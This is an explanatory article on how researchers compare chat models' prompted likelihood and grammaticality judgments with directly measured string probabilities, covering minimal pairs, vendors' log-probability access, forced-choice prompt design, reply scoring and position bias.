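# Eliciting Likelihood Judgments from Chat Models by Prompting, and Controlling for Label and Position Bias

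## What a sentence likelihood is, and why chat models rarely reveal it

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Linguists, psychologists and engineers use these probabilities to find out what a model has learned from its training data, for example whether it assigns a higher probability to "Every child has studied" than to "Every child have studied". A researcher with access to the model's internal numbers can compute the probability of each sentence, which is called direct measurement. A researcher without that access can ask the model which of two sentences is likelier and record the reply, which is called a prompted judgment or, in some of the literature, a metalinguistic judgment.

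Direct measurement and prompting need not agree. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, illustrate the difference with the fragment "The keys to the cabinet". Direct measurement compares the model's probabilities for "is" and "are" straight after the fragment. Prompting puts the fragment in a question about which word is most likely to come next, and compares the probabilities of "is" and "are" after the question. A model that did the second task perfectly would give the same probabilities both times, but nothing in how it is built guarantees this. Prompting also introduces biases unrelated to the sentences, such as favouring the option that is labelled A or comes first. Researchers use prompting despite these problems because most leading chat models no longer let them measure probabilities directly.

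### Tokens and string probability

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard function converts the scores into next-token probabilities, which add up to one. After "The keys to the cabinet", a good model of English assigns a high probability to "are", a lower one to "is", and almost none to "banana".

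The probability of a whole sentence follows from these by multiplication. Take the probability of the first token, multiply by the probability of the second given the first, then by the probability of the third given the first two, and so on to the end. The result is the string probability. Since the product of many numbers below one soon becomes too small to handle comfortably, researchers take logarithms, which turns the product into a sum:

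$$\log P(s) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log P(w_n \mid w_1, \dots, w_{n-1})$$

Here $s$ is the sentence, $N$ is its number of tokens and $w_n$ is the token in position $n$. If three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, the string's probability is their product, 0.01. Their natural logarithms are −0.69, −2.30 and −1.61, which sum to about −4.6, the logarithm of 0.01. Log-probabilities are never above zero, and a value nearer zero means a more likely string.

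Longer sentences tend to score lower, because each extra token multiplies the probability by another number below one. Many researchers therefore divide the summed log-probability by the number of tokens, which is called length normalisation. This can change which sentence scores higher. Suppose one sentence has a log-probability of −12.0 over 6 tokens, and another has −12.6 over 7. The first is about 1.8 times as probable as the second, but the second has the higher mean log-probability per token, at −1.8 against −2.0.

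Both answers are valid. The sum measures how probable the exact text is, and the mean measures how predictable its tokens were on average. A researcher who wants to check a prompted judgment against a computed likelihood must decide beforehand which one it should match, since an ordinary prompt using the word "likelier" doesn't specify. The mean also depends on how a particular model's vocabulary splits words, so a rare name that breaks into four well-predicted pieces can raise the mean of the whole sentence. When both sentences have the same number of tokens, the sum and the mean rank them the same way, because dividing two sums by the same number cannot change their order.

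### Minimal pairs

A string's probability depends on more than its length. Common words and ordinary subjects raise it. "He went to the store" should be more probable than "Cordelia went to the store", even though both are equally grammatical. To isolate one feature, researchers build minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ only in that feature, and check which sentence gets the higher probability.

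The practice has critics. Some linguists conclude that probability is the wrong tool for studying grammar because a sentence can be grammatical but very improbable, as Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" was when he coined it. Evelina Leivada and colleagues have argued that people can judge a sentence without seeing it paired with another. If string probability revealed whether a sentence is grammatical, they say, grammatical sentences should score above some threshold and ungrammatical ones below it.

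Hu, Wilcox and colleagues answered this in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2026), which derives the use of minimal pairs from a model of how text comes about. A writer has a message $m$ in mind and puts it into words either according to the grammar ($g = 1$) or with an error ($g = 0$). The probability of a string adds up all the routes that could have led to it:

$$P(s) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(s \mid m, g)\,P(g \mid m)\,P(m)$$

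A string is grammatical if it is the correct wording of some message. Any other string is ungrammatical and can arise only through error. Strings with errors are usually close to the correct wording, because each further error has a small probability, about $\epsilon$, divided among $K$ possible slips.

Their toy example has eight strings, made by combining "The" or "A" with "moon" or "moons" and "emerge" or "emerges". Three are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". Pairing each of these with each of the five ungrammatical strings gives 15 pairs, of which 7 are minimal pairs, whose strings differ in only one word. Meaning can affect the probabilities even in a minimal pair. For example, GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, gives "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom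 write about several moons.

Six assumptions turn this picture into predictions:

1. Each message has exactly one grammatical wording. (To make this hold, Hu and colleagues count a choice of wording as part of the message, so "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" carry different messages.)
2. Most messages come out grammatically, so $\epsilon$ is small.
3. The chance of an error varies little from one message to another, compared with how much the messages themselves vary in probability.
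4. No sentence under study lies in a crowd of sentences with far more probable messages, any of which could have produced it by a slip.
5. Messages several errors away are not so much more probable that they make up for the extra errors.
6. The messages one slip away from the ungrammatical member are about as probable, relative to the intended message, in one pair as in another.

With these in place the sums collapse. Write $m^*$ for the message that the pair shares, $s$ for the grammatical member and $s'$ for the ungrammatical one. Then, approximately,

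$$\log P(s) \approx \log P(m^*), \qquad \log P(s') \approx \log P(m^*) + \log \epsilon + \log A$$

where $A$ is the constant that the sixth assumption supplies. Subtract the second from the first and the message drops out. What remains is $-\log \epsilon - \log A$, in effect the price of the error. That is the case for minimal pairs in one line, and it also shows how a pair goes wrong. Compare "Cordelia went to the store herself" with "He went to the store herself". The second is ungrammatical, but the messages nearest to it are far more probable than anything about Cordelia, so nothing cancels. A model that gives the second sentence the higher probability may still have learned the rule for reflexive pronouns.

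The same algebra applies to likelihood in the everyday sense. If both sentences in a pair are grammatical, each sentence's log-probability is roughly the log-probability of its message, so the difference shows which message is more probable. For example, "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview" test plausibility because both sentences have the same grammar.

Hu and colleagues drew three predictions from the framework and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. They used two open base models for each language. The English models were GPT-2 and Meta's much larger Llama-3-70B.

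The first prediction is that the log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair should be correlated, because the sentences share a message, and that the correlation should weaken as the sentences differ more in meaning. Hu and colleagues measured this difference by converting each sentence into a vector with a separate model and taking the distance between the two vectors. Both parts of the prediction largely held. This is a weak test, though, because two sentences that share nearly all their words would have similar log-probabilities on almost any account of where those numbers come from.

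The second, stronger prediction is that the difference in log-probability within a pair should follow the difference in how acceptable people find the two sentences. The acceptability ratings came from earlier studies, in which people rated sentences from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and a textbook of Chinese syntax in isolation on a seven-point scale. Hu and colleagues first discarded the quarter of pairs whose members differed most in spelling, since some of the published "pairs" had almost nothing in common. The differences in log-probability and acceptability correlated in both languages. In English the correlation weakened as the meanings of the two sentences diverged, which the framework also predicts, but in Chinese they found no clear sign of this. They suggest that distances in meaning may have varied less in the Chinese data, or that the Chinese sentence-vector model may have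 been weaker. The Chinese set was also small, with 213 items against 1,883 in English.

The third prediction is that no threshold will separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences once the pairs are pooled, because differences in message outweigh differences in grammar. Hu and colleagues measured the separation by the chance that a randomly drawn grammatical sentence outscores a randomly drawn ungrammatical one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect sorting. They tried five scores, including the sum of the token log-probabilities, their mean, and SLOR, which subtracts the logarithm of each token's general frequency from that token's log-probability before averaging. None got above 0.75. The mean and SLOR did best, so length normalisation helps somewhat. When the same kind of material was compared in pairs, the models gave the grammatical sentence the higher score about 80% of the time.

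The framework leads us to expect the missing threshold that Leivada and colleagues hold against probability, so it is not evidence that a model lacks grammar. However, the difference between 0.75 and 80% is not large, and pairing still gives the wrong result in about one comparison in five, either because the model has missed the rule or because the two sentences differ in more than the intended way.

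### Which models have these probabilities

Hu and colleagues worked with base models, which most people who use AI never encounter. A base model has had only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. An instruction-tuned model has had further training on requests and suitable responses. A chat model is trained for conversation, often with reinforcement learning on ratings of its replies, and receives text as turns between a user and an assistant. A reasoning model generates intermediate reasoning before it answers.

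All four compute next-token probabilities at every step, because that is how they produce text. In a base model, the probability of a sentence estimates how often such text turns up in the world. Later training changes this, so a chat model's probability for a reply reflects what its makers wanted an assistant to write. Every closed chat model still has these probabilities internally, but people outside the company can see them only if its programming interface, or API, provides them. The API is how outside software sends text to the model and gets results back.

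### Three levels of access

At the fullest level of access, a researcher can supply any text and get a log-probability for every token in it. Anyone who can download and run an open model has this access. One pass over the sentence gives all the log-probabilities that need to be summed.

The middle level provides log-probabilities only for text the model writes. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of the company's main interfaces, describes one option that returns the log-probability of each output token and another that returns up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. The lowest level returns only text.

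The middle level is not enough to score a sentence. Suppose the target is "The archer released the interview". If the researcher puts the sentence in the prompt, the interface returns no scores for it, because it scores only the reply. The researcher might instead send "The archer released the", ask the model to continue, and look for "interview" among the candidates for the first token of the reply. But an implausible word, the kind such experiments study, may well fall outside the top 20, and then the researcher learns only that its probability is no higher than that of the twentieth candidate.

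If "interview" does appear on the list, the researcher has one term of the sum and needs a new request for every other token in the sentence. Each term is also the wrong quantity, because it is the probability of a token at the start of an assistant's reply, after a user has asked for a continuation. The formula uses the probability of the token straight after the earlier words of the sentence. The interface also has a setting that raises or lowers the score of chosen tokens, which a researcher can use to push a particular word into the reply. At best this avoids the limit of 20, but the probability still depends on the surrounding conversation.

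Asking the model to repeat the sentence word for word also fails. Every token of the sentence now gets a score, but the scores measure copying rather than the sentence's likelihood. Once the sentence is in the prompt, a competent model gives each next word of the copy a probability close to one, whether or not the sentence is plausible, so both sentences in a pair get log probabilities near zero.

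The middle level can supply the probability of a short answer, such as the label of one option in a two-way question. The result is still a prompted judgment, but a more informative one.

### Access from 2023 to late 2026

OpenAI once offered the fullest level of access. Hu and Levy used it in 2023 for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models, but excluded ChatGPT and GPT-4 because the company did not then provide token probabilities for chat models. Two days before a conference accepted their paper, OpenAI stopped providing gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's log-probabilities for arbitrary tokens.

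OpenAI later offered the middle level of access for chat models, then began to withdraw it with its reasoning models. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user wrote that log-probabilities had been missing from every reasoning model since o1-preview, the company's first. OpenAI's documentation supports this for the GPT-5 generation. According to *Using GPT-5.4*, requesting log-probabilities raises an error on the original GPT-5 and its mini and nano versions. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 accept the request only when reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much working the model generates, is "none".

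Requests that the documentation allowed sometimes failed in practice. Developers in another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, ran the same request on several models with reasoning off. They got back the log-probability of the chosen token, but asking for two or more alternatives caused a server error on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A later post reported that GPT-5.4 now returned 20 alternatives, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. This matters a good deal for a two-way question, because the probability of the rejected option would appear among the alternatives.

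The 2026 flagship does not offer the middle level at all. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and states that the model supports neither log-probabilities nor reasoning effort "none". OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability settings whenever reasoning is on. GPT-6.1 Sol therefore cannot use them either, because its reasoning cannot be switched off. The same instruction implies that three cheaper models still accept them.

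| OpenAI models | Log-probabilities of output tokens |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | No; the request raises an error |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | Only with reasoning effort "none" |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | Only with reasoning effort "none" |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |

It is less clear whether log-probabilities are available for GPT-6.2, released on 17 November. Its changelog entry does not mention them. OpenAI's reference page shows a sample response from GPT-6.2 Astra with an empty log-probability field, but the sample request does not include log-probabilities, so the empty field does not show whether they are available.

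Google opened the middle level and closed it again in much less time. On 16 July 2025, Dong (2025) announced in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* that the Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, would return scores for the chosen token and its top alternatives. Developers used the feature on preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. According to the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, requests then began to fail with a message that the model did not support it. In a later thread, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, the user J_Kvt asked whether this was a fault or a decision. The reply described it as "WAI" (working as intended) and added that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". J_Kvt reported that the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them.

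This evidence is weaker than the evidence for OpenAI because it comes from an undated forum reply, not a documentation page, and the reply leaves out Gemini 4. The error message from Google's own service does support the reply. Another developer reported in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* that Google's newer Interactions API lacked the log-probability fields of the interface it was meant to succeed.

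Anthropic's interface for Claude had no log-probability setting through 2025, so researchers who studied the models in those years worked from their written answers. Researchers must now do the same with GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and, if the forum reply is right, the Gemini 3 models.

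## How a pair of sentences becomes a forced-choice question

A researcher who can see only a model's replies has to turn each pair of sentences into a question, and the wording can change the answer. Oba and Sugawara (2026) did this with GPT-5 in *CxMP*, a benchmark that tests whether models understand constructions, which are grammatical patterns with their own meaning. For example, "He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma" implies that helping Emma is harder than helping Lisa. They scored open models by string probability, but they couldn't get probabilities from GPT-5, so they used a prompt.

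### One item, from stimulus to score

A CxMP item starts as a template with gaps for the participants, the verb and the other words. A chat version of GPT-5 filled the gaps with common nouns such as "teacher" and "student", and Oba and Sugawara then made further versions with people's names, such as "Gianna left Nancy with a receipt". A second sentence tests whether the reader understands who did what. The correct version is "The one who provided the receipt is Gianna", and the incorrect version ends in "Nancy" instead. The model chooses between two texts, each containing the first sentence and one version of the second, so they differ only in the last word.

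Oba and Sugawara also used a language model to check that the two sentences of each item fitted together, and dropped the items that failed. Because a model closely related to GPT-5, the model under test, wrote the stimuli, they may be easier for GPT-5 than for other models. The answer key seems sound, since three native speakers judged each of 896 items and a majority agreed with the key on 96.65% of them.

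Oba and Sugawara sent GPT-5 one pair at a time, with the two texts labelled A and B. The prompt told the model to choose the text with the higher likelihood, and to evaluate the entire text in doing so. Chance decided whether the correct text was A or B, so that a liking for one letter would not systematically raise or lower the score. They describe this prompt but do not print it. A reconstruction from their description might read:

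> Below are two short texts, A and B. Choose the one with the higher likelihood. Compare the texts as wholes, and not only the words in which they differ. Answer with one letter, A or B.
>
> A: Gianna left Nancy with a receipt. The one who provided the receipt is Nancy.
>
> B: Gianna left Nancy with a receipt. The one who provided the receipt is Gianna.

Here B is correct, so the reply "B" scores one and "A" scores zero. The model's accuracy is its mean score over all pairs. The request for a single letter is a guess, because the description leaves out the reply format. The description also leaves out how the researchers read the replies and how much reasoning they let GPT-5 do.

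### The whole-sentence instruction

Oba and Sugawara instructed the model to evaluate the entire text because it might otherwise rely on local cues. A model that compared only "is Gianna" with "is Nancy" could answer without using the first sentence, perhaps by picking the more common name.

It may seem odd to ask for a comparison of whole texts when nearly everything in them is identical. Direct measurement shows what the request amounts to. Write $c$ for the shared text up to the last word, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ for the two names. If each name is one token, and we ignore the full stop, the shared part cancels:

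$$\log P(c\,n_1) - \log P(c\,n_2) = \log P(n_1 \mid c) - \log P(n_2 \mid c)$$

String probability therefore also reduces to the probability of the last word given everything before it. A prompted judgment meant to stand in for string probability has to use the same context. The instruction should be read as a request to use the first sentence, and a model can attend mostly to the last word as long as it judges that word in context.

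The cancellation is less exact in the score that Oba and Sugawara used for open models, because that score divides by the number of tokens. As with any length-normalised score, a name that splits into several well-predicted tokens can raise the mean, so the sentence containing it can score higher because of length alone. GPT-5's prompted answers don't have this particular problem, so the two methods can disagree on an item for reasons unrelated to the construction.

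Oba and Sugawara report no comparison of GPT-5's answers with and without the instruction, so we don't know how many answers it changed, if any.

For computed probabilities, there is better evidence that the choice between judging a word and judging a sentence matters. Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) tested this in the second experiment of *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, using 100 items from an earlier study of how people understand language. One target sentence, "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail," is strange on its own and after a sentence saying that Anna was a very cute child, but it makes sense after a sentence about a girl who dressed up as a canary for Halloween. Kauf and colleagues called a model sensitive to context on an item if it gave the target a higher probability after the sentence that makes sense of it than after the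 other one.

They scored this in two ways, on the base and instruction-tuned versions of three open models with 7 billion parameters each. The models passed on 90% to 99% of items when scored on the probability of the target word alone, "beak", and on 76% to 84% when scored on the probability of the whole target sentence. Including the later words hid part of the effect because a model adjusts quickly once it has read "beak", however unexpected the word was. In some cases, it gave "and a bright yellow tail" a higher probability after the unhelpful context than after the helpful one.

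The whole-sentence score did worse than the word score only when the model had to distinguish a helpful context from an unhelpful one. The two scores were about equally good at distinguishing a plausible sentence from an implausible one without context, and at showing that the canary sentence made the target more probable than it was alone.

This difference hardly arises for most CxMP items, because the contrasting word comes last and only a full stop follows it. It could arise in an experiment whose contrast falls early in the sentence. There the whole-sentence instruction calls for a judgment closer to string probability, which may be a poorer measure of whether one word fits its context. Presenting the two canary items as options A and B and asking which entire text is likelier would also be a mistake, because the answer would depend partly on how common the two context sentences are.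 Kauf and colleagues avoided this by scoring only the target, given the context. In CxMP both options begin with the same sentence, so the probability of that sentence favours neither option.

Kauf and colleagues also asked the models, yes or no, whether the sentence in each of these items made sense given the context. Most of the base models favoured one answer regardless of the item. The instruction-tuned models broadly followed the human pattern, but they rated the canary sentence too low when given the context that explained it. Their similarity to the human pattern, where 1 means identical, was 0.13 to 0.30 when measured by prompting and 0.40 to 0.51 when measured by the probability of the target word.

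### Swapping the names

A model may not follow the instruction, so CxMP also uses its stimuli to guard against shortcuts. For constructions with two participants, Oba and Sugawara made a second version of each item with the names switched. "Gianna left Nancy with a receipt" also appears as "Nancy left Gianna with a receipt", which changes the correct answer. Each construction also has two test sentences, here one about who provided the receipt and one about who received it. Pairing each name order with each test sentence gives four versions, and the table shows how two simple shortcuts perform on them.

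| First sentence | Question | Correct answer | Always "Gianna" | Always the first name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gianna left Nancy with a receipt | Who provided it? | Gianna | Right | Right |
| Nancy left Gianna with a receipt | Who provided it? | Nancy | Wrong | Right |
| Gianna left Nancy with a receipt | Who received it? | Nancy | Wrong | Wrong |
| Nancy left Gianna with a receipt | Who received it? | Gianna | Right | Wrong |

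Both shortcuts score 50% over the four versions, but swapping the names exposes only the preference for "Gianna". A model that always picks the first name answers both versions of the first question correctly, so the second question is needed to detect it. Both checks are independent of the labels A and B, which the researcher assigns after choosing the texts.

Oba and Sugawara measured the effect of the swap on OLMo-2, an open model with published snapshots from different stages of its training. They defined the bias as the size of the difference between the mean scores on the original and switched items. The bias started low, rose, and fell again towards the end of training. They interpreted this as the model first answering at random, then learning shortcuts, and finally becoming more accurate. They did not report the bias for GPT-5, so we have no direct evidence from the swap about whether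 GPT-5 took shortcuts under the prompt.

The bias was clearest for common nouns, as the construction of the items would predict. "The teacher taught the student" is the original, in the natural order, and "The student taught the teacher" is the swap, so a model that habitually picks the teacher as the one who teaches does better on originals than on swaps. For personal names, the difference between the two means is a weaker test. A model that prefers "Gianna" to "Nancy" gets some originals right and others wrong, depending on which role each name fills, and over many items the means can come out equal. Counting the items that a model gets right both before and after the swap would reveal such preferences.

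Two of the nine constructions have no switched versions because they have no second person to swap. One of these is the conative, as in "She kicked at the ball", which suggests an attempt that may have failed. People's majority vote matched the answer key on 67.86% of conative items, the lowest rate for any construction. A model's low score on the conative may therefore be due as much to the items as to the model.

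### What the question asks for

The prompt for GPT-5 used the word "likelihood", while the people who checked the CxMP items chose the "more plausible" continuation. The more likely sentence in a pair may not be the more plausible one.

A question about which sentence is likelier can be about the text or the event it describes. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, avoided this ambiguity by asking 100 participants which of two eight-word sentences they were likelier to come across in real life, in speech or writing. That question is about how often the text occurs, which is the closest everyday equivalent of string probability.

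A sentence's plausibility depends on the situation it describes. In one of their prompts, Kauf and colleagues defined a completely plausible sentence as one whose situation "commonly occurs in the real world". "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop was bought by the teacher" describe the same situation, so they should be equally plausible, though one wording may well be more common in English. People can also write about rare events more often than common ones, because they tend to write about what is new or unusual and leave out what everyone knows.

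The word "likely" can mean either of these. An earlier study, whose ratings Kauf and colleagues reused, explained "plausible" to participants as "likely to occur in the real world". A chat model asked which sentence is "likelier", with no further explanation, might reasonably interpret the word either way. Kauf and colleagues tried "is likely" and "makes sense" in place of "is plausible" and found the same general pattern of results. This is weak evidence that the wording is harmless, because two of their three model families answered at chance level on all the main prompts, so their results reveal little about the effect of changing the wording.

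Acceptability, by contrast, is whether a sentence sounds like a proper sentence of the language, so "The laptop bought the teacher" is grammatically acceptable but very implausible. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, asked GPT-5.4 simply, "Which sentence is grammatical?" This question works only if exactly one of the two sentences is grammatical. That is true of their materials, because the researchers built one sentence of each pair to break a rule, but the question has no correct answer when both sentences are grammatical.

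"Better" and "more natural" can cover both cases, but they are vague. For *BLiMP-RO*, a set of Romanian sentence pairs, Popa, Feroiu and colleagues (2026) asked people which variant was more natural. In most pairs, only one sentence was meant to be grammatical. In 20 items both were, and the researchers expected people to prefer one of them. Participants chose the expected sentence 96% of the time in the first group and about 97% in the second. Popa and colleagues could tell that the two groups tested different things only because they had classified the items themselves, not from the answers. "Better" is even vaguer. A chat model could choose the sentence that is clearer, more polite or more accurate, and each would be a fair reading of the question.

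*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) argues that in a forced choice, seeing the sentences side by side makes it clearer what to evaluate. If two sentences differ only in "has" and "have", almost any question about quality becomes a question about agreement. The comparison stops helping when the sentences differ in several ways at once. Golan and colleagues used pairs such as "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand" and "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him". All ten people who saw this pair thought they were more likely to encounter the sentence about rust, whereas GPT-2 gave the other one a much higher probability. Both sentences are passable English, so a question about grammar would give the reader little basis for choosing.

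Golan and colleagues treated answers to their question as a measure of acceptability so that they could compare people with models on one scale. They acknowledge that this is an assumption. When the two sentences have different faults, a person has to decide which fault is worse, and that may be a different mental task from judging how often one would encounter a sentence.

In the Gianna item, the competing readings lead to the same answer. The first sentence makes one ending true and the other false, so the correct text is both likelier and more plausible, and a reader checking only for truth would also choose it. The answer is therefore robust to wording, but GPT-5 could have scored well by checking which ending was true, without estimating any likelihood.

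### From reply to score

Researchers need to convert whatever the model writes into a choice. Yang and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to "Respond with exactly one character: A or B", which leaves little to interpret. They also randomised the order of the two sentences, in case the model favoured A. Accuracy ranged from 91.6% to 100% across nine kinds of sentence, each with 500 pairs. They ran this test to check the benchmark's quality and provide a reference point. For the small models they had trained themselves, they used computed probabilities to score the models instead.

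If the prompt asks for a strict answer format, the rule for reading replies should be equally strict. *Irish-BLiMP* (2025), a test of Irish grammar, counted a reply from a closed model such as GPT-5 as correct only if it exactly matched the correct letter. Kauf and colleagues compared a looser rule, which let the model write up to 20 tokens and then looked for replies with exactly one valid number, with a stricter one, which used software to block every token except the permitted answers. The results were roughly the same. Blocking tokens requires control over how the model generates text, which a user of a closed chat model may not have.

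Searching a longer reply for a letter is riskier than searching it for a number, because "A" is also an English word. A program that takes the first capital A will misread "A more likely text is B". In one version of the CxMP items, the option labels A and B are also ambiguous because the participants have names such as "Name A" and "Name B". If the question is who provided the receipt, the reply "A" could mean the first text or the person called Name A. Labels that don't appear in the stimuli, such as 1 and 2 in this case, would avoid this ambiguity.

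Some replies will still be unusable, because the model refuses, explains itself at length or says that both sentences are fine. Studies handle such replies in different ways. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a multiple-choice test of mathematics, required closed models to put their answer inside a tag and marked any reply in another format as wrong. *From Associations to Activations* (2026), which had models pick related words from a list, repeated the request when a reply broke the rules.

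How the researcher handles unusable replies affects the score. Suppose a model gives 950 usable replies to 1,000 pairs, and 855 of them are correct. Accuracy is 90% if the researcher drops the other 50, 85.5% if they count as wrong, and 88% if each counts as half a point, as a coin toss would on average. Dropping them inflates the score the most when the model tends to refuse on the hardest pairs. Counting them as wrong makes the score depend on whether the model follows the format as well as on its knowledge of the language. Retrying keeps every pair in the test, but it may produce the same reply if the temperature is zero. The temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token, and at zero the model takes the most probable one. Readers can calculate all three accuracy figures if the report gives the number of unusable replies.

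Ties raise a similar difficulty. Two string probabilities are almost never equal, so direct measurement almost always produces a winner, however narrow. A forced choice also produces a winner because it allows no third answer, and the chosen letter doesn't show whether the model had a strong preference or none. When Popa and colleagues had annotators check a larger set of pairs, the annotators could mark both sentences as correct, but then had to say which they preferred. A prompt could use the same two steps to keep the information that a forced choice loses.

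Reasoning is harder to control than format. A model writes its tokens in order, so an explanation can influence the choice only if it comes before the letter. Telling the model to reply with one character removes the visible explanation, but a reasoning model can still work through the question in text that the user never sees. *Irish-BLiMP* set the temperature to zero and reduced or switched off reasoning wherever the model allowed it. Switching reasoning off is no longer possible with every model. GPT-6 Astra, for example, does not support that setting.

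Whether a model reasons before answering matters for any comparison with string probability. A model that reasons can work out who must have had the receipt and then select the matching text, which is closer to solving a puzzle than to reporting how probable a text is. Oba and Sugawara designed their prompt to give GPT-5 no advantage over models scored by direct computation, but if GPT-5 reasoned before answering, it had an advantage that no wording of the prompt could remove.

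### Changing the rest of the prompt

A researcher also has to decide how long the instructions should be and whether to assign the model a role. Liu and Reiter (2026), in *Linguistically-Informed Evaluation of LLMs on Acceptability Judgments in a Forced-Choice Paradigm*, tested these choices on sentences from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. They describe the material as 150 pairs, one per grammatical phenomenon. After removing two duplicates, they had 148 phenomena with eight pairs each, or 1,184 pairs.

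They compared three prompts. The first, taken from an earlier study of ChatGPT, asks the model to act as a linguist and explains the task at some length. The printed version begins "Dear ChatGPT", although they also used the template for Claude and Llama. The second is shorter and casts the model as a participant in an experiment. The third splits the short prompt between the system message, which holds standing instructions, and the user's message. All three ask which sentence is more grammatically acceptable and restrict the reply to "sentence 1" or "sentence 2".

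Liu and Reiter gave each of five models every pair 50 times, at a temperature of 0.5, and recorded how often the model chose the sentence that linguists had judged more acceptable. They excluded replies of "equally acceptable" or "unknown". They compared the models' rates with those of 307 people, using a distance that is zero when two sets of rates have the same distribution. They consider distances up to 0.05 highly similar.

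Changing the prompt made little difference. The largest change in any model's distance was 0.010, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which went from 0.042 with the linguist prompt to 0.052 with the short one. Claude did best with the linguist prompt and Llama 4 Maverick did best with the divided prompt, at 0.015, so no prompt was best for every model. Each model's correlation with the human rates across types of grammatical phenomenon changed by less than 0.10. With only about a dozen types to correlate, changes of that size could easily be due to chance.

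GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o have identical results for both of the shorter prompts, on the distance and on two separate correlations. Two different models are unlikely to match so exactly, so the most likely explanation is a copying error. The figures for the other three models show no such problem. Liu and Reiter also describe the divided prompt inconsistently. Their main text puts the sentence pair in the system message, but their appendix shows it in the user's message.

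The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that adding a role and a longer explanation to the prompt does little to help a model that can already do the task. It cannot show that "likelier" and "more acceptable" are interchangeable, because all three prompts used the same criterion. Liu and Reiter also do not report randomising which sentence came first. In the examples they print, sentence 1 is always the acceptable one. If the other pairs followed the same order, a model that tended to choose the first sentence would have scored well under every prompt, and the differences between the prompts' effects would have looked smaller than they were.

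## Showing sentences one at a time or in pairs

Liu and Reiter's three prompts all showed the model both sentences of a pair. A researcher can instead show each sentence alone and compare the two answers. The usual single-sentence formats are a yes/no question, such as "Is this sentence plausible?", and a rating scale, often from 1 to 7. Both require more than a comparison does, because the model has to decide how good a sentence must be to get a "yes" or a 5.

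### Why a single sentence needs a threshold

Suppose a model computes a score $x(s)$ for how acceptable or likely a sentence $s$ is. To answer a yes/no question, it also needs a threshold $c$, and it replies "yes" when $x(s) > c$. A seven-point scale needs six thresholds, one between each number and the next. A forced choice between two sentences needs none, because the model only has to check whether $x(s_1) > x(s_2)$.

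The thresholds must also stay the same from one sentence to the next. Researchers often send each sentence in a separate request, which doesn't include the model's earlier answers. If the thresholds shift between requests, the worse of two sentences of similar quality can get the more favorable answer.

The table gives invented probabilities that a model will answer "yes" when asked whether a sentence is grammatical.

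| Grammatical sentence | "Yes" | Ungrammatical version | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| I ate an apple | 0.99 | I eated an apple | 0.85 |
| Every child has studied | 0.98 | Every child have studied | 0.93 |
| The keys to the cabinet are here | 0.90 | The keys to the cabinet is here | 0.66 |
| The cup that the runner who the club hired won was stolen | 0.62 | The cup that the runner who the club hired was stolen | 0.54 |

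At temperature zero, this model answers "yes" to all eight sentences, so its accuracy is 50%, no better than chance. Yet it ranks all four pairs correctly. Raising the threshold for "yes" to a probability of 0.95 would make six of the eight answers right. No other threshold does better, because the hard but grammatical sentence about the cup scores below "I eated an apple".

A researcher who sees only the written replies gets eight identical answers and cannot recover the ranking. The researcher can instead ask for the ranking directly with a forced-choice prompt. But because the prompt is different, a model that ranks sentences well by its "yes" probabilities may not choose well between two of them shown together.

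Ratings can work better than this suggests. Qiu, Duan and Cai (2024), in *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople*, tested the February 2023 version of ChatGPT on the *Linguistic Inquiry* sentences that Liu and Reiter later used. They tried three formats, with 50 runs per item. In the first, ChatGPT scored each sentence relative to a reference sentence with a fixed score of 100, "Who said my brother was kept tabs on by the FBI?" The second format used a seven-point scale, and the third used a forced choice.

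ChatGPT chose the grammatical sentence in 88% of its forced choices, and people did in 89%. It gave the grammatical sentences a higher average rating in 139 of the 148 phenomena when it rated them against the reference sentence, and in 141 when it used the seven-point scale. These counts do not show that ChatGPT had a stable threshold, because Qiu and colleagues compared two average ratings for each phenomenon. Averaging over eight sentences and 50 runs also evened out much of any drift in how ChatGPT used the numbers.

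They still recommended adding a forced choice, because a rater who gives one sentence a 5 and a later one a 6 may not find the first one worse. However, ChatGPT's ratings correlated with people's item by item at 0.69 and 0.72, while its rates of choosing the grammatical sentence correlated with theirs at only 0.39. The choice rates probably correlated less because both people and ChatGPT chose correctly nearly every time on most pairs, which left little variation.

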